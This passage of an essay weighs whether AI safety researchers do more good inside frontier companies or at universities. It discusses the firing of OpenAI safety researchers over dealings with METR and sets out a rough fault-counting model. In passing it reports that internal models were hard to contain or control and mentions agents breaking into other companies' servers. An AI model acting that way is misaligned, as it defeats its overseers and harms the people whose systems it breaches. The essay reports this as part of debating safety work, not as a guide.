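*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives the researchers' side. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The three researchers wrote that he had carefully removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired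 them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Both accounts could be largely true. An investigator needs sensitive information, so somebody at the company has to decide what to hand over, and a researcher who wants the investigation to succeed may interpret the confidentiality rules in favor of sharing. OpenAI has good reasons for such rules, because a document about one incident can reveal an unreleased model's abilities or an unfixed security hole. But a company can also use a confidentiality rule to get rid of people who have helped an investigator more than it wanted.

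The question would be much easier to settle with the wording of the policy, a list of what each researcher sent, and information on whether colleagues who had shared similar material kept their jobs, but none of this is public.

The three also wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they used to. That could happen even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them. An employee who has to answer METR's questions next month needs to know exactly what Korbak did wrong. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent its staff a memo about the dispute. Unless the memo or their managers made the limits clear, a careful employee would tell METR less.

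A professor on leave can take that risk more easily than most people. Cohen and Tiku both report that Tsimerman is on leave from his university, though Rieger describes him as leaving it. If OpenAI dismissed him, he could return to his post, and as a Fields medallist he would have no trouble getting journalists to listen.

### Many of the staff already have doubts

In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow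 its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

If the companies keep their best models to themselves, outside researchers will fall further behind, which strengthens the case for joining them. But the report weakens the idea that someone less worried would otherwise take the job. Safety teams attract worried people, and fellowships such as Anthropic's and MATS train more of them every few months. Whoever takes the post Tsimerman turns down would probably share his fears but be a weaker mathematician. The idea fits senior executives better, since a company choosing a head of research may well prefer someone who is relaxed about the risks.

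When doubt is widespread, staff can also act together, which gives them power that no individual has. OpenAI's employees did this in 2023, when they threatened to resign unless Altman returned, but they have never done it to stop a model. Ngo could fairly point out that they had a lucrative share sale to protect at the time.

### One researcher, two jobs

A rough calculation shows which of these disagreements matter most. Suppose a safety researcher will spend three years either at a frontier company or at a university, looking for serious faults in AI models. Count only the faults that companies fix because of her:

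*faults fixed because of her = (h − r) × p × n*

Here *h* is the number of faults she finds, *r* is the number that someone else would find if they held the post instead, *p* is the chance that a company fixes a fault it hears about, and *n* is the number of companies that have the fault and hear about it. Nobody has measured any of these, so the values below are guesses.

| | At a company | At a university |
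|---|---:|---:|
| Faults she finds (*h*) | 10 | 5 |
| Faults her replacement would find (*r*) | 8 | 3 |
| Chance that a company fixes each (*p*) | 50% | 20% |
| Companies that can act on it (*n*) | 1 | 3 |
| Faults fixed because of her | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The calculation assumes that:

- all faults do equal harm, whether she finds them before or after release;
- the company keeps her findings to itself, while the university lets her publish everything;
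- her replacement would do nothing useful in any other job;
- her work has no effect on the law or on how fast the company develops new models.

She finds twice as many faults at the company as she would outside, and the company is more than twice as likely to fix each one. She still achieves slightly less there, because her replacement would have found most of the same faults. If the replacement would find only six faults, her total at the company doubles to 2.0. A researcher who wants to join should therefore ask how much better she is than the next candidate, which is harder to judge than whether the work is important. Nobody knows how much better Tsimerman is than the next candidate. Luca Ambrogioni, a machine-learning professor, compared Tsimerman's appointment to hiring Lionel Messi as a project manager.

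Her courage in reporting faults matters just as much. If she is as timid as Ngo expects and reports only half of the faults she finds beyond her replacement's total, her result at the company falls to 0.5. Even if the company fixed everything she reported, her result would be only 1.0, less than the university's 1.2.

Changing the assumptions can raise or lower the result. A fault that lets agents break into other companies' servers is much worse than an ordinary one, and insiders are more likely to catch it before it does any harm. If faults caught inside matter twice as much on average, the company's total rises to 2.0. But safety research often makes models more useful, which helps the company build and sell the next one sooner. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* adds that companies can use such work to look careful and avoid stricter rules. If her work indirectly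 caused one additional serious fault in three years, she would have achieved nothing overall at the company. An exceptionally able recruit could do more good, but could also do more harm in this way.

Influencing legislation could matter more than anything in the table. A university researcher whose evidence persuades a legislature to require a safety test affects every company at once, including those that would have ignored her. Any one researcher is unlikely to do this, but the possibility is the main thing Chandar and Frazier want to preserve. A company employee would find it harder to persuade a legislature, because lawmakers would have to wonder whose interests she was serving.

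A researcher can make this choice more than once. Holden Karnofsky tried to influence OpenAI from its board before he joined Anthropic's staff, and Tsimerman can return to Toronto. Someone who goes back to a university after a year or two knows which tests the companies trust and which they ignore. People listen to Ngo, Kokotajlo and Coxon partly because they used to work at these companies.

According to 虎嗅网, staff who leave a company may lose shares they have already earned unless they sign an agreement not to disparage it. A professor who plans to join for two years and then tell the public what she learned needs to ask about those terms before she accepts the job.
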